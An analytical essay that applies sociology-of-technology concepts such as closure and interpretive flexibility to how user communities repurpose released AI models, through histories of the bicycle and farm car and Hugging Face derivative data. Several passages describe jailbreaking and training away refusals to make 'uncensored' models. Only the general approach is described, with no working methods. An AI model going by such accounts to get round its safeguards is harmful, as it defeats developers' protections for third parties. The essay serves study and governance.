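# How user communities reinterpret and repurpose released AI models

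## What closure means, and how a released model can be changed

People outside an AI company often use its models for purposes the company did not plan, and sometimes for purposes it tried to prevent. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, from patterns in a vast body of writing. Its *intended behaviour* is what its developer trained and documented it to do and to refuse. Releasing the model does little by itself to hold anyone else to that behaviour. Some people retrain a model to draft legal documents or to handle a language with few speakers. Others remove its refusals or find prompts that get around them, and some use it as a companion.

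Sociologists of technology found the same pattern in older machines, and two of their terms describe it well. *Interpretive flexibility* means that different groups understand the same artefact differently and see different problems and uses in it. *Closure* happens when people stop disputing what an artefact is for and how to build it, though later users can reopen the dispute.

### The bicycle before anyone agreed on it

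Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, developed both ideas through the history of the bicycle. Their approach, the social construction of technology, rules out explaining a design's success by calling it the best, because "best" depends on who is judging and what they want the design for. In the 1880s several bicycle designs competed at once, and nobody could see the line that conventional histories draw from the high-wheeled "Ordinary", or penny-farthing, to the low, chain-driven bicycle people ride today. Manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that now look like dead ends, while Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which already had a fairly low front wheel and a rear chain, failed commercially.

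To follow such a contest, an analyst first identifies the *relevant social groups*. A relevant social group consists of people who share one meaning of an artefact. They may work for one firm or belong to no organisation, and they need not use the artefact. Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels, among the relevant groups for the bicycle. The groups matter because, on this account, a feature of an artefact is a problem only if some group sees it as one.

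The men who rode the high-wheeler were young, had "means and nerve", and rode for sport. They wanted speed. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a rider who turned them at angular velocity ω on a wheel of radius r travelled at v = ωr. Riders can only pedal so fast, so going faster required a larger wheel. One turn of the pedals carries a 40-inch wheel about 3.2 metres and a 56-inch wheel about 4.5 metres. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last high-wheelers, had a 56-inch wheel.

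Women and older men saw the same wheel as dangerous. The rider sat almost directly above its centre, so a brick in the road could stop the wheel suddenly and throw the rider over the handlebar. Convention also confined women to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine adviser assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. These groups needed the opposite design, with a lower front wheel, a saddle further back and a fork with more slope. Designers built such machines too, including the Xtraordinary of 1878.

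Pinch and Bijker respond to an objection from the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who pointed out that it is easy to show that the social meaning of television varies with its setting, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television set varies too. They answer that interpretive flexibility covers design as well as opinion, since one reading of the high-wheeler led to bigger wheels and the other to smaller ones. This harder claim is also the one worth testing for AI models. One group thinks a model that declines to explain how to pick a lock is working properly, while another thinks it is broken and may have the means to rebuild it.

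### How a dispute ends

A *closure mechanism* is whatever ends such a dispute. Pinch and Bijker describe two. In both, it is enough for the relevant groups to come to see the original problem as solved, even if no one has solved it.

One mechanism is persuasion, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. An advertisement for the Facile, a smaller high-wheeler with a front wheel of 40 or 42 inches, promised "almost absolute safety". Engineers knew this was untrue, because the rider still sat high and far forward. Pinch and Bijker call the advertisement an attempt at closure and give no evidence that it worked, but they also describe a successful case from astronomy. In 1967 the physicist Robert Dicke's measurements of a slightly flattened Sun caused a controversy because they supported rivals of Einstein's theory of gravity. By 1974 theorists had published eighteen major papers against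 him. Then Henry Hill made a new measurement that contradicted Dicke's, and from then on physicists cited Hill whenever the question came up. Nobody explored the loopholes in Hill's experiment. It convinced physicists at large more than it convinced the few specialists in the dispute, as is usual with rhetorical closure. A developer's announcement that its model is safe may likewise convince the public more than it convinces specialists.

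The air tyre won acceptance by a different route, closure by redefinition of the problem. Dunlop and its other early backers offered it as a cure for vibration, from which small-wheeled bicycles suffered badly, but hardly anyone wanted it for that purpose. Sporting cyclists on their high wheels did not regard vibration as a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, some feared that it would slip on muddy roads, and makers already sold sprung frames and saddles to anyone bothered by the shaking. The public laughed at it. Spectators also laughed when it was fitted to a racing bicycle, until it outpaced every rival on the track. Soon handicappers had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against it, and before long no serious racer would ride anything else. Sporting cyclists still did not regard vibration as a problem, but they now wanted the tyre as a solution to a different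 one, how to go as fast as possible.

This outcome was not inevitable. A race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads, as Pinch and Bijker remark, and speed need not be a bicycle's most important quality. Racing closed the debate over the tyre for sporting cyclists and the public, but they write that how the engineers came to accept it is "another story".

They therefore use a companion term, *stabilization*, for the degree to which a group takes a design for granted, which can differ from one group to the next. The safety bicycle took nineteen years to stabilize. In 1879 people saw a jumble of two- and three-wheeled machines. By 1898 "safety bicycle" meant low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres, and a speaker no longer had to mention any of them. The number of specifications that people still feel obliged to add is therefore a measure of stabilization, but only a rough one,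 because patents include more of them than handbooks do, however settled opinion is.

Writers in this tradition differ on how many groups must be content before a design is closed. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman (2002) write that design continues until the artefact poses no problem to *any* relevant group, after which modification stops. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), similarly writes that stabilization comes when all the problems that the various groups attach to the artefact are gone. The air tyre did not meet that standard when it came to dominate racing. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, allows for more outcomes: groups may reach a consensus, they may go on competing over the meaning, or one group may dominate and assert its own definition.

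Domination matters here because critics have long complained that the approach neglects money and institutions. Prell studied how an information system for young people was developed in Troy, New York, and found that access to resources determined who led the project and what course it took. Two university professors ran the project, and a $900,000 grant they won with a colleague paid for the programmers. Leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so very few groups can make one from scratch, even though many have views on what it should be.

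Closure can also be reversed, though Prell thinks this is rare. Rosen (2002) describes how, as cars spread in the twentieth century, people came to see the bicycle as sporting equipment or a child's toy and no longer as transport. By then, rural Americans had also reopened the design of the car.

### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

A language model's design lies in its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it outputs, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. According to Bengio and colleagues, training begins with a general stage called pre-training. The developer runs an immense body of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information and can continue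 almost any text, but it has no consistent way of answering or declining requests.

*Post-training*, the training after the general stage, supplies that by teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers do part of it by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new data, in this case examples of the answers they want. They do another part with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they do not.

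OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents both stages for two models that anyone can download. OpenAI pre-trained them on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out harmful material, especially about hazardous biology. The larger model, with about 117 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours of processor time. OpenAI then post-trained the models to reason through problems, use tools, refuse requests for things like illicit advice, and keep refusing under pressure. The company writes that the models follow its safety policies "by default", that is, until somebody changes how they behave.

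*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an influential finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them. They found that further training can then revive those capabilities with little data.

### Three places to act on a model

Outsiders can act on a finished model through the conversation, through the instructions and software around it, and through the weights.

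Users make no lasting change to a model by talking to it. Whatever a user types joins the text that the model continues, and so affects what comes next. *Jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to do by conversation what its developer trained it to refuse, works this way. So does asking it to play a character or be a friend. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) contrasts this with older tools. A hammer's uses as a tool and as a weapon exist before anyone picks it up, whereas a language model's use takes shape during the exchange. If that is right, interpretive flexibility now takes very little effort. A user who dislikes a model's manner can change it by typing a sentence, whereas a cyclist who disliked the high wheel needed a workshop to alter it.

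*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) holds that people rarely use a bare model in practice, and lists the databases, tools, memory, system prompts, user interfaces and procedures for human review that usually come between them and the weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that whoever runs the service places ahead of the conversation. Its effect can be large. For example, one line in the system prompt of OpenAI's downloadable models switches them between low, medium and high reasoning effort. A service may also run filters that block harmful requests or answers. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing.

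Whoever controls the system message has authority over the model. OpenAI trained its downloadable models to resolve conflicting instructions by following the system message first, then the application's developer, then the user. OpenAI can keep the top rank for itself on its own servers, but whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system message, so the model is trained to put that person's instructions first.

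Changes to the weights alter a model most deeply, and they persist. A *derivative model* is any model that starts from another model's weights. People make derivatives by fine-tuning the whole model or by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. They also combine the weights of several related models into a *merge*, and make *quantized copies*, compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. OpenAI did some of this compression itself, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the smaller of its two models runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Makers who deliberately remove a derivative's trained refusals call the result an *uncensored model*. *Tamper resistance* is the degree to which trained limits survive later changes to the weights.

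### What the developer can still change

All of this depends on how the developer releases the model. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Many developers hold that an "open-source" model must also come with its training data, as Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*. Most publicly released models come without that data, but the weights are what matter for repurposing a model.

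| Where outsiders act | What the developer of a hosted model can still do | What the developer of an open-weight model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Monitor use, block requests, retrain the model against new tricks | Nothing in conversations with copies that others run |
| Instructions and software | Rewrite the system prompt, filters and tools at any time | Publish advice, which whoever runs the copy may ignore |
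| The weights | Replace them for every user at once | Publish a new version, while the old one stays in circulation |

The two columns overlap a little. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface (Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example), but the altered copy stays under the provider's control. A website that distributes open-weight models can also take one down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect the copies already on other people's machines.

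When OpenAI published its two models, it warned that determined attackers could retrain them to get past the refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Anything OpenAI wanted to last therefore had to be in the weights at release. It called the accompanying document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

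A provider that hosts a model may alter or withdraw a version that users have grown attached to, and those users have no copy of their own. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it unchanged for as long as the hardware lasts.

### Closed for whom?

The provider of a hosted model can change it for every customer on any day after release, which a bicycle maker could not do with bicycles it had already sold. The sociology of the bicycle does not readily account for this kind of control. The provider can also keep the design fixed while users go on disagreeing about what the model is for, and each jailbreak attempt is a sign of that disagreement. This might count as closure on Prell's account, because one group dominates, but it would not on Klein and Kleinman's, because the model still poses a problem for somebody.

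When a model's weights are open, its provider can no longer stop people from changing it, and disagreement can produce rival designs, as it did with the high-wheeler. Closure would then have to meet a stricter standard, in which people who can change a model's intended behaviour leave it alone because they take it for granted, as cyclists came to take the diamond frame for granted. Persuasion might bring that about. So might a redefinition of the problem, if the makers of derivatives found their own reasons to want refusals. A business, for example, might not want its AI shop assistant to discuss explosives. The label "uncensored" suggests that closure has not happened yet, because people who use it accept that models normally refuse some requests but object to their doing so.

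A developer may regard a model's behaviour as settled at release, but other people and organisations have yet to agree or to find that they have no choice. They include firms that build products on the model, hobbyists who download it, people who talk to it every evening, and governments that worry about its misuse. What would it mean for the model's intended behaviour to be closed, and for whom?

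## How farmers reopened the design of the car, and what that says about AI models

By 1909 manufacturers had largely settled what a car was: a large vehicle for carrying people, with the engine at the front and the drive at the rear. American farmers had already been using cars for other work for several years. They jacked them up in the yard and ran saws, pumps and washing machines from the wheels. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, tell this story partly to correct the theory that Pinch had built with Bijker. Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle followed a design that was still in dispute, and Kline and Pinch concede that its notion of closure, the point at which a design is settled, was "a little too rigid". It could not explain how people reopen a finished design by using it, as they do with AI models after release.

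### From devil wagon to power plant

Country people were hostile to the car at first. City people out for a drive frightened horses and ran over chickens, and country people called the cars "devil wagons". Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. Kline and Pinch treat this hostility as a serious rival interpretation of the car, because its success would have changed the design, and the car might have remained a short-distance vehicle for cities. The opposition faded as manufacturers brought out cheaper cars that could cope with rutted roads, above all Ford's Model T of late 1908, and as influential farm papers began to promote them. By 1920 some 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, against 24 per cent of other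 households.

Some of the new owners used their cars to power other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt, a Kansas farmer, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to block up the rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, grinder, saw or pump, so that the engine drove the machine instead of the car. Others powered hay balers, cider presses and cream separators this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to run his sheep shears. A farmer in Maine put his car to so many uses that in 1915 the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or a piece of farm machinery.

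It is hard to know how common this was. In interviews in the 1990s, seven of twenty-three New York farm families recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or source of power. The sample is small and the families were remembering events from long before, but advertisements of the time also suggest that there were plenty of customers.

Farm men did nearly all of the converting. Many had already run steam and gasoline engines, and skill with machinery was part of being a man on the farm. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had reworked a car for such a purpose, an independent farmer who pulled a hay rake with hers in 1918. A photograph from about 1930 shows a Kansas farmer with a Model T that he has jacked up to drive a washing machine, while his daughter does the washing. Reopening the car's design therefore took skill as well as access to a car,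 and using that skill on the car confirmed the men's position as the people who understood machines.

### How the manufacturers responded

Manufacturers at first warned against using a car as a stationary engine. In 1906 the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about the practice, and six firmly opposed it. The seventh, REO, did not approve either, but its representative thought farmers could save a good deal of labour if they harnessed the power properly. The manufacturers mainly worried about damage to the engine or to the differential, the gear that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. With one wheel raised and the other on the ground, only the raised wheel spun, which strained the gear. The warning was technically sound, though several farmers wrote in to say that the practice had worked well for them. For the next decade the paper advised its readers to buy a stationary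 gasoline engine, a product it regularly advertised.

Ford was friendlier at first. One of the earliest published photographs of the practice, from 1903, shows Henry Ford sawing wood with a car. For years the company supported its slogan, "the universal car", by printing stories in its magazines about farmers who did their chores with a Model T.

Meanwhile, other firms began to sell what farmers had been improvising. The first power kits appeared by 1912, and advertisements for them multiplied in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce. Many of these kits removed the fault the manufacturers had warned about. A $35 kit from Minnesota took power directly from the crankshaft at the front of the car, so nobody had to jack up a wheel. The *Rural New Yorker* recommended kits of this type in 1919, when it was already carrying advertisements for them.

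More elaborate kits turned the car into a tractor. They typically included large drive wheels, a heavy axle, a bigger radiator and gears that cut the speed to about three miles an hour. They cost between $97.50 and $350. Kline and Pinch counted twenty-two companies that made them. Most seem to have been short-lived, but the Pullford Company of Illinois advertised its kit from 1917 until at least 1940. Its standard picture at first showed a cheerful young man ploughing with a car he could later drive to town, but from 1930 it showed an older farmer whose car had permanently become a tractor.

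Ford's attitude hardened once it had its own plans for trucks and tractors. In February 1916 it threatened to take dealerships away from dealers who converted its cars into "trucks and other makeshifts". In September 1917, having just launched a truck, it advised dealers not to sell truck kits either. Kit sales kept rising, and in April 1918 the company warned that altering a car in this way would void the warranty.

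Kline and Pinch treat the dealers as a relevant social group in their own right. Like many farmers, dealers saw the car as a machine for many purposes, and they made money from that view, but their business depended on Ford. Ford could therefore make them help bring about a closure they did not want, a closure mechanism that Kline and Pinch call "contractual power". This power was limited because a dealer could leave Ford for another manufacturer, and the kit makers had no contract with Ford.

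Tractor manufacturers tried to go further. In late 1918 their trade association asked the War Industries Board, which was rationing iron and steel, to "prohibit entirely" the manufacture of attachments that turned cars and trucks into farm tractors. Kline and Pinch could not find out whether the board agreed.

Better products probably did the most to end farmers' repurposing of the car. Early gasoline tractors had been heavy and expensive, like the steam engines they were based on. From the war years onwards, manufacturers designed smaller and cheaper ones, and later models had rubber tyres, a pulley for belt work and a hitch that stopped a light tractor from rearing up. Ford's one-ton truck of 1917, together with the warranty rule, helped end the trade in truck conversions. From 1915, Maytag offered a washing machine with its own gasoline engine.

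Even so, tractors and trucks took decades to replace cars for farm work, mainly because farmers were short of money in the 1920s and 1930s and already owned cars. A 1929 survey of 538 prosperous Minnesota farms found cars on more than 90 per cent of them, tractors on nearly half and trucks on about a third. Federal loans in the 1930s helped more farmers to buy equipment. Kline and Pinch date closure to the early 1950s, when farm people had stopped grinding grain and ploughing fields with their cars. This was about half a century after Schmidt's letter.

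The responses come down to four, which later sections will use to sort what AI companies do:

1. *Warn*: tell users that an unintended use is unsafe or unsound. Most carmakers did this in 1906, and farmers carried on.
2. *Bind by contract*: make dealers or owners lose something if they alter the product or help others to do so. Ford could reach its dealers and its warranty holders, but not the kit makers.
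3. *Commercialize*: sell people the means to do what they are already doing. Accessory firms did this for farmers and made the unintended uses easier and safer.
4. *Replace*: offer a separate product that does the new job better. Tractors and trucks did this, slowly.

Unlike the rest, commercializing supports the new use instead of discouraging it. It can also lead to a new product, as it did with the mountain bike. In the 1970s, Rosen writes, a group of riders in northern California rebuilt old Schwinn children's bicycles to race down a mountain. Schwinn noticed how many spare parts the group was ordering and brought out a mountain bike, the Clunker Five, which failed. Another company, Specialized, succeeded from 1981 with a model based on the work of Tom Ritchey, who had improved on the riders' early designs.

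### Pretrained models as cars

Salesforce researchers Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) applied the farmers' story to AI in *Pretrained AI Models*. They wrote about models that had already gone through expensive general training and that anyone could download. They distinguished the *producers* of these models from *lead users*, the technically skilled people who adapt them. Producers tend to compete on a single scale, such as a leaderboard for language tasks, while lead users want a model to do something new and care little how many others want the same thing.

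Varshney and colleagues' main example was Google's language model BERT. Within about a year of its release, users had adapted it for clinical medicine, scientific research, story writing and patent law. By August 2019 they had made more than 4,000 "forks" of it, or copies to build on, on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a similar history. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and listed several good and bad uses it foresaw, from writing assistants to spam. Lead users soon turned a smaller version into a tool that predicts the next piece of code, a use that was not on the list that Varshney and colleagues quote.

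They called a pretrained model a "computationally immutable mobile", adapting the sociologist Bruno Latour's phrase for things that travel without changing. Every download is bit-for-bit identical, and few users could afford to retrain such a model from scratch. They compared it to a car engine, which is hard to modify without special equipment. But the model remained open to interpretation because users could fine-tune it for their own tasks. One common method was to freeze the early layers, which capture general features of the data, and retrain only the last few on new examples.

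Their cost estimates show why users worked this way. Training a model from scratch cost about $50,000 for XLNet, $60,000 for RoBERTa and $250,000 for GPT-2. Fine-tuning BERT to answer questions about a text cost about $3, so training one of these models cost roughly 17,000 to 83,000 times as much.

On this basis, Varshney and colleagues criticized AI governance, which at the time concentrated on producers and the moment of release. That approach does not cover the people who find new uses for a model, or how the model changes after release. They made the same criticism of the documentation that researchers were then proposing, which would list a model's intended uses and safety properties but not how those properties might change with fine-tuning, and which had no expiry date. They wanted producers and lead users to share responsibility, and they wanted somebody to monitor models in use,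 as regulators watch for the side effects of medicines already on sale.

They doubted that producers could solve the problem by withholding models. OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A student using computing power from Google then reportedly reproduced it, though he also decided not to release his copy.

This criticism has held up well. OpenAI conceded most of it in 2025, when it warned that people could retrain its downloadable models and that it could not recall them. However, Varshney and colleagues get one historical detail wrong. They write that the farmers' inventiveness pushed Ford itself to create conversion kits, but Kline and Pinch, whom they cite, report that outside firms made the kits and that Ford threatened dealers who sold them. The mistake matters because it presents a conflict between a producer and its users as a partnership.

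The claim about immutability has aged. It was always hard to reconcile with the $3 estimate, and altering weights has since become cheap for much bigger models too. The standard version of BERT has 110 million weights, and the larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models has about a thousand times as many. People can now change models of that size by training only an adapter, and merging existing models may need no further training. But producing a leading model costs far more than it did in 2019, so the gap between those who can make one and those who can alter one has grown.

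Farmers reinterpreted the car in both ways. Running a belt off a jacked-up wheel gave the car a new use without changing its design, much like talking a model into playing a role. The tractor kit replaced the wheels and the axle, which is closer to fine-tuning. In 2019 the engine seemed a good comparison for the part of a model that users would leave alone, but in today's open-weight models that part is one of those users change most readily.

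### Objections to the theory

Critics have long doubted that a theory about groups and meanings can explain who gets their way. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known attack in a 1991 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, sums it up as four complaints: researchers in this tradition neglect the consequences of technology, overlook groups shut out of the design, miss the deeper cultural and social causes of technical choices, and avoid judging whether a technology is good or bad. Brey thought that only the complaint about deeper causes challenged the method itself, and that the others just showed how narrow the research had been.

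Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defends the refusal to judge as a rule of method. Historians should not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because they need to explain how people came to agree that it worked. They can follow this rule without finding all technologies equally acceptable. Aibar also replies that Winner misread the approach's treatment of power, since it accepts that social groups are unequal and usually do not reach closure by democratic agreement. He adds that people can always reopen a closed design if they put in enough work, so there is no single best moment for democratic control. Varshney and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about AI when they objected to governance that stops at release.

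Klein and Kleinman develop the point about power in *The Social Construction of Technology*, using the farmers' car as an example. Kline and Pinch had written that opposition to the car faded partly because its advantages became "all too clear-cut". That is an odd explanation for a theory which holds that advantages depend on who is judging. Klein and Kleinman would instead examine how well organised the opponents were, what resources each side had, and how advertising and lower prices affected demand.

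The criticism is fair to that sentence but less fair to the whole article, which mentions cheaper cars and the farm papers' campaign. The episode of the Ford dealers is also a partial answer to it. Klein and Kleinman argue that a powerful organisation can force closure on those who depend on it, even if the product does not work for them, which is close to what Ford did. For AI models, their argument would suggest asking whether the people who adapt a model still need anything from its developer once they have the weights.

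It is harder to find the groups that were excluded from the design process. Bijker's method was to "roll a snowball" by interviewing a few of those involved, asking them which other groups matter, interviewing those, and continuing. Klein and Kleinman object that nobody will name a group that has been kept out. For example, lamp manufacturers and electricity companies agreed on a high-intensity fluorescent lamp that kept up sales of both bulbs and power. A more efficient design would have let customers buy less electricity, but, as Bijker noted in passing, "the public was not informed". Kline and Pinch had already answered a similar complaint from Winner by arguing that historians can deliberately look for groups that were likely to be marginalised, such as women or African Americans. This is sensible, though it depends on the historian thinking of the right group.

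People who neither build nor use AI models are the easiest to overlook. Varshney and colleagues mention DeepNude, a 2019 app that used an existing image-altering technique to turn ordinary photographs of women into realistic nudes. Its creator was a lead user who found a new function for the technique, as the theory describes. The women in the photographs had no part in this, and a study that followed only producers and lead users might have missed them.

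A last objection is that some products never settle. Rosen's example is the mountain bike frame. The Californian riders liked a frame whose angles put their weight well back, which helped on fast descents. Riders in the logging country of the Northwest, who had to get over small logs, wanted steeper angles for better control. By about 1989, designers had arrived at a compromise that worked both uphill and downhill. Then, in brochures for 1992, some manufacturers announced that the right angles depended on the rider's size, which reopened the question. Rosen concluded that the mountain bike would never settle permanently, because its makers depend on bringing out new models for small and changing markets.

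According to Klein and Kleinman, designs also fail to reach closure in the American system for buying weapons, but for a different reason. So many groups have access to the decisions that project managers keep adding features. Language models seem vulnerable to both problems, since developers replace them often and many groups make demands of them.

The best reply is that closure can apply to some features of a product and not others. The mountain bike kept most of the features of the safety bicycle while people argued about its angles. Similarly, hardly anyone now disputes that a chatbot should follow instructions, but people disagree sharply about which instructions it should refuse. This defends the concept, but if closure can be partial, temporary and reversible, almost any course of events will fit it. The theory then becomes better at describing disputes than at predicting how they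 will end.

### Where the comparison with the car breaks down

After one farmer converted a car, a neighbour who wanted to do the same needed his own car and either the skill to convert it or a factory-made kit. Factories needed steel to make the kits, which is why the tractor manufacturers complained to the board that rationed it. By contrast, someone who alters a model's weights can put the file online for everyone else to use at almost no cost. Skill and materials limit the reinterpretation of AI models much less, because one competent person can supply a whole community.

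Copies of a model's weights also do not wear out, so a developer who publishes a better model has to wait until people want it. With cars, owners had a reason to consider a tractor or a truck each time an old one wore out.

Anyone who attached a belt to a Model T could use it to drive a saw, and Ford could object only by letter. An AI developer can train a model to refuse some uses. This is a fifth response, which the carmakers did not have, and it gives users something new to contest. A person who strips out a model's refusals is undoing something the developer put there on purpose, whereas the farmer with a belt was adding a use the manufacturer had not provided.

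The two cases also differ in who may be harmed. A farmer who ignored the warnings risked damaging his own car's differential, so the threat of a voided warranty gave him a reason to hesitate. Someone who misuses an AI model may harm a stranger instead, and free models seldom come with a warranty that could be voided.

Replacing modified products with better ones probably worked best on the farm, but it will work for only some users of AI models. Tractors won because they ploughed better than converted cars. If a law firm has retrained a developer's model, the developer might win the firm back by offering a model that drafts better contracts. But it can't win back someone who wants a model that never refuses, unless it is willing to sell one.

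## How one released model becomes thousands

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of AI models using records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The public family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members. Volunteers and other organisations made many of them by starting from IBM's weights. Of the eighteen models descended directly from the original, thirteen were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but the family still reached a fifth generation.

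Most direct descendants of IBM's model therefore came from people who wanted to run it with fewer computing resources, not to change its behavior. A large family of derivatives shows that a model has spread, but it is evidence of interpretive flexibility only if their makers changed what the model does.

### Four ways to make a derivative

Full fine-tuning changes the model the most, since it adjusts every weight. It takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must track an adjustment for each weight. The result is a complete model as large as the original. With 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes.

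An adapter can do much the same job with far fewer numbers. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. One such matrix, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 entries. In the best-known kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the maker leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the software can add the two together:

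W′ = W + BA

B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 in total, 0.8 per cent as many as W has. At two bytes per entry, W takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte.

The number 16 is the adapter's *rank*. It restricts the change to 16 independent directions, however many entries BA has, but that is often enough for a narrow task. Crisostomi (2026) found in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that even full fine-tuning tends to produce changes that are close to low rank. In experiments on image-recognition models, Crisostomi compressed those changes heavily and kept 99 per cent of the accuracy. An adapter does nothing without the model it belongs to, so its maker can publish a tiny file and leave users to download the original model from the developer.

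Merging needs no training at all. In its simplest form, the maker takes several fine-tunes of one base model, works out how far each has moved from the base, and adds a weighted sum of those differences back to it:

merged = base + α₁(first fine-tune − base) + α₂(second fine-tune − base) + …

If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a version trained on computer code and 0.47 in a version trained on Japanese, the differences are +0.06 and −0.03. With both α's set to 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. Doing this for billions of weights can produce a model that writes code for people who ask in Japanese. An α can also be negative, so somebody can make the base less toxic by training a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting difference from the base.

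The rule depends on a shared base model, because the units inside a network have no natural order. Two networks that started from different random weights might compute exactly the same thing, with unit 7 in one computing what unit 212 computes in the other. Adding their weights position by position would combine unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base start with its arrangement of units and mostly keep it. Crisostomi has developed a method for lining up the units of separately trained networks, but the merges that people share online mostly rely on the models sharing a base.

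People can merge models on a home computer, sometimes without a graphics processor, and they don't need the data used for fine-tuning. Crisostomi estimates that merges make up roughly 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores. In 2019 Varshney and colleagues associated leaderboards with producers, but merging let lead users compete as well because it takes little computing power.

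Quantizing is meant to leave the model's behaviour as it was. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, and the file stores a separate scale for each small block of weights. The rounding shrinks the 14-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes.

The rounding does alter the model, though. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) introduces a measure of the distance between two models' weights, which runs from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. For one small model, the 8-bit copy was 0.02 from the original, the 4-bit copy 0.26 and the 3-bit copy 0.53. The median distance for 59 fine-tunes of various models was 0.14. So the 4-bit copy was further from its original than a typical fine-tune, even though it was meant to be the same model in a smaller file. When outputs were compared instead, the two had changed by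 about the same amount. Results from a single small model can't show how common this is, and the distance doesn't show which behaviours have changed.

### Three million models

According to Ritch, Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation. The rest do things like recognise speech, make pictures and classify documents. The total had nearly tripled since December 2024, when Choksi, Mandel and Benthall counted 1.12 million for *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (2025).

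Most of these models attract little attention. Choksi and colleagues found that 91.5 per cent of the models they counted had never received a comment or a suggested change on the site. Where people did discuss a model, activity lasted about six weeks on average. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in downloads. By August 2025 the site had 1.88 million models. About a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each, while 2,875 accounted for half of all downloads. Many of the three million are probably experiments, intermediate versions or files uploaded for the uploader's own convenience.

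Most large model families are broad and shallow, with many direct descendants of one popular base model, but Laufer and colleagues traced some lines through nearly forty generations. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

### What changes from parent to child

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model it was derived from and by what method. They can also state its licence, languages and task, and write a *model card*, a page that describes the model and its limits. Laufer and colleagues collected this information for 1.86 million models. They treated the labels as a kind of DNA, scoring two models as similar if they shared labels and giving rare labels more weight.

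Models from the same family resembled one another more than models picked at random, and two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. If changes from one generation to the next were random, the two fine-tunes would differ more from each other than from the parent. The finding therefore means that fine-tuners working separately tend to change the same things in the same direction. However, the comparison used the models' labels rather than their behaviour, and some of the likeness may come from software that puts the same labels on everything it uploads.

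The licence changed between parent and child in about 48,000 of some 320,000 recorded pairs (15 per cent), usually to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence with it, and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people want openness more than they fear enforcement. The same pattern could also arise if people pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

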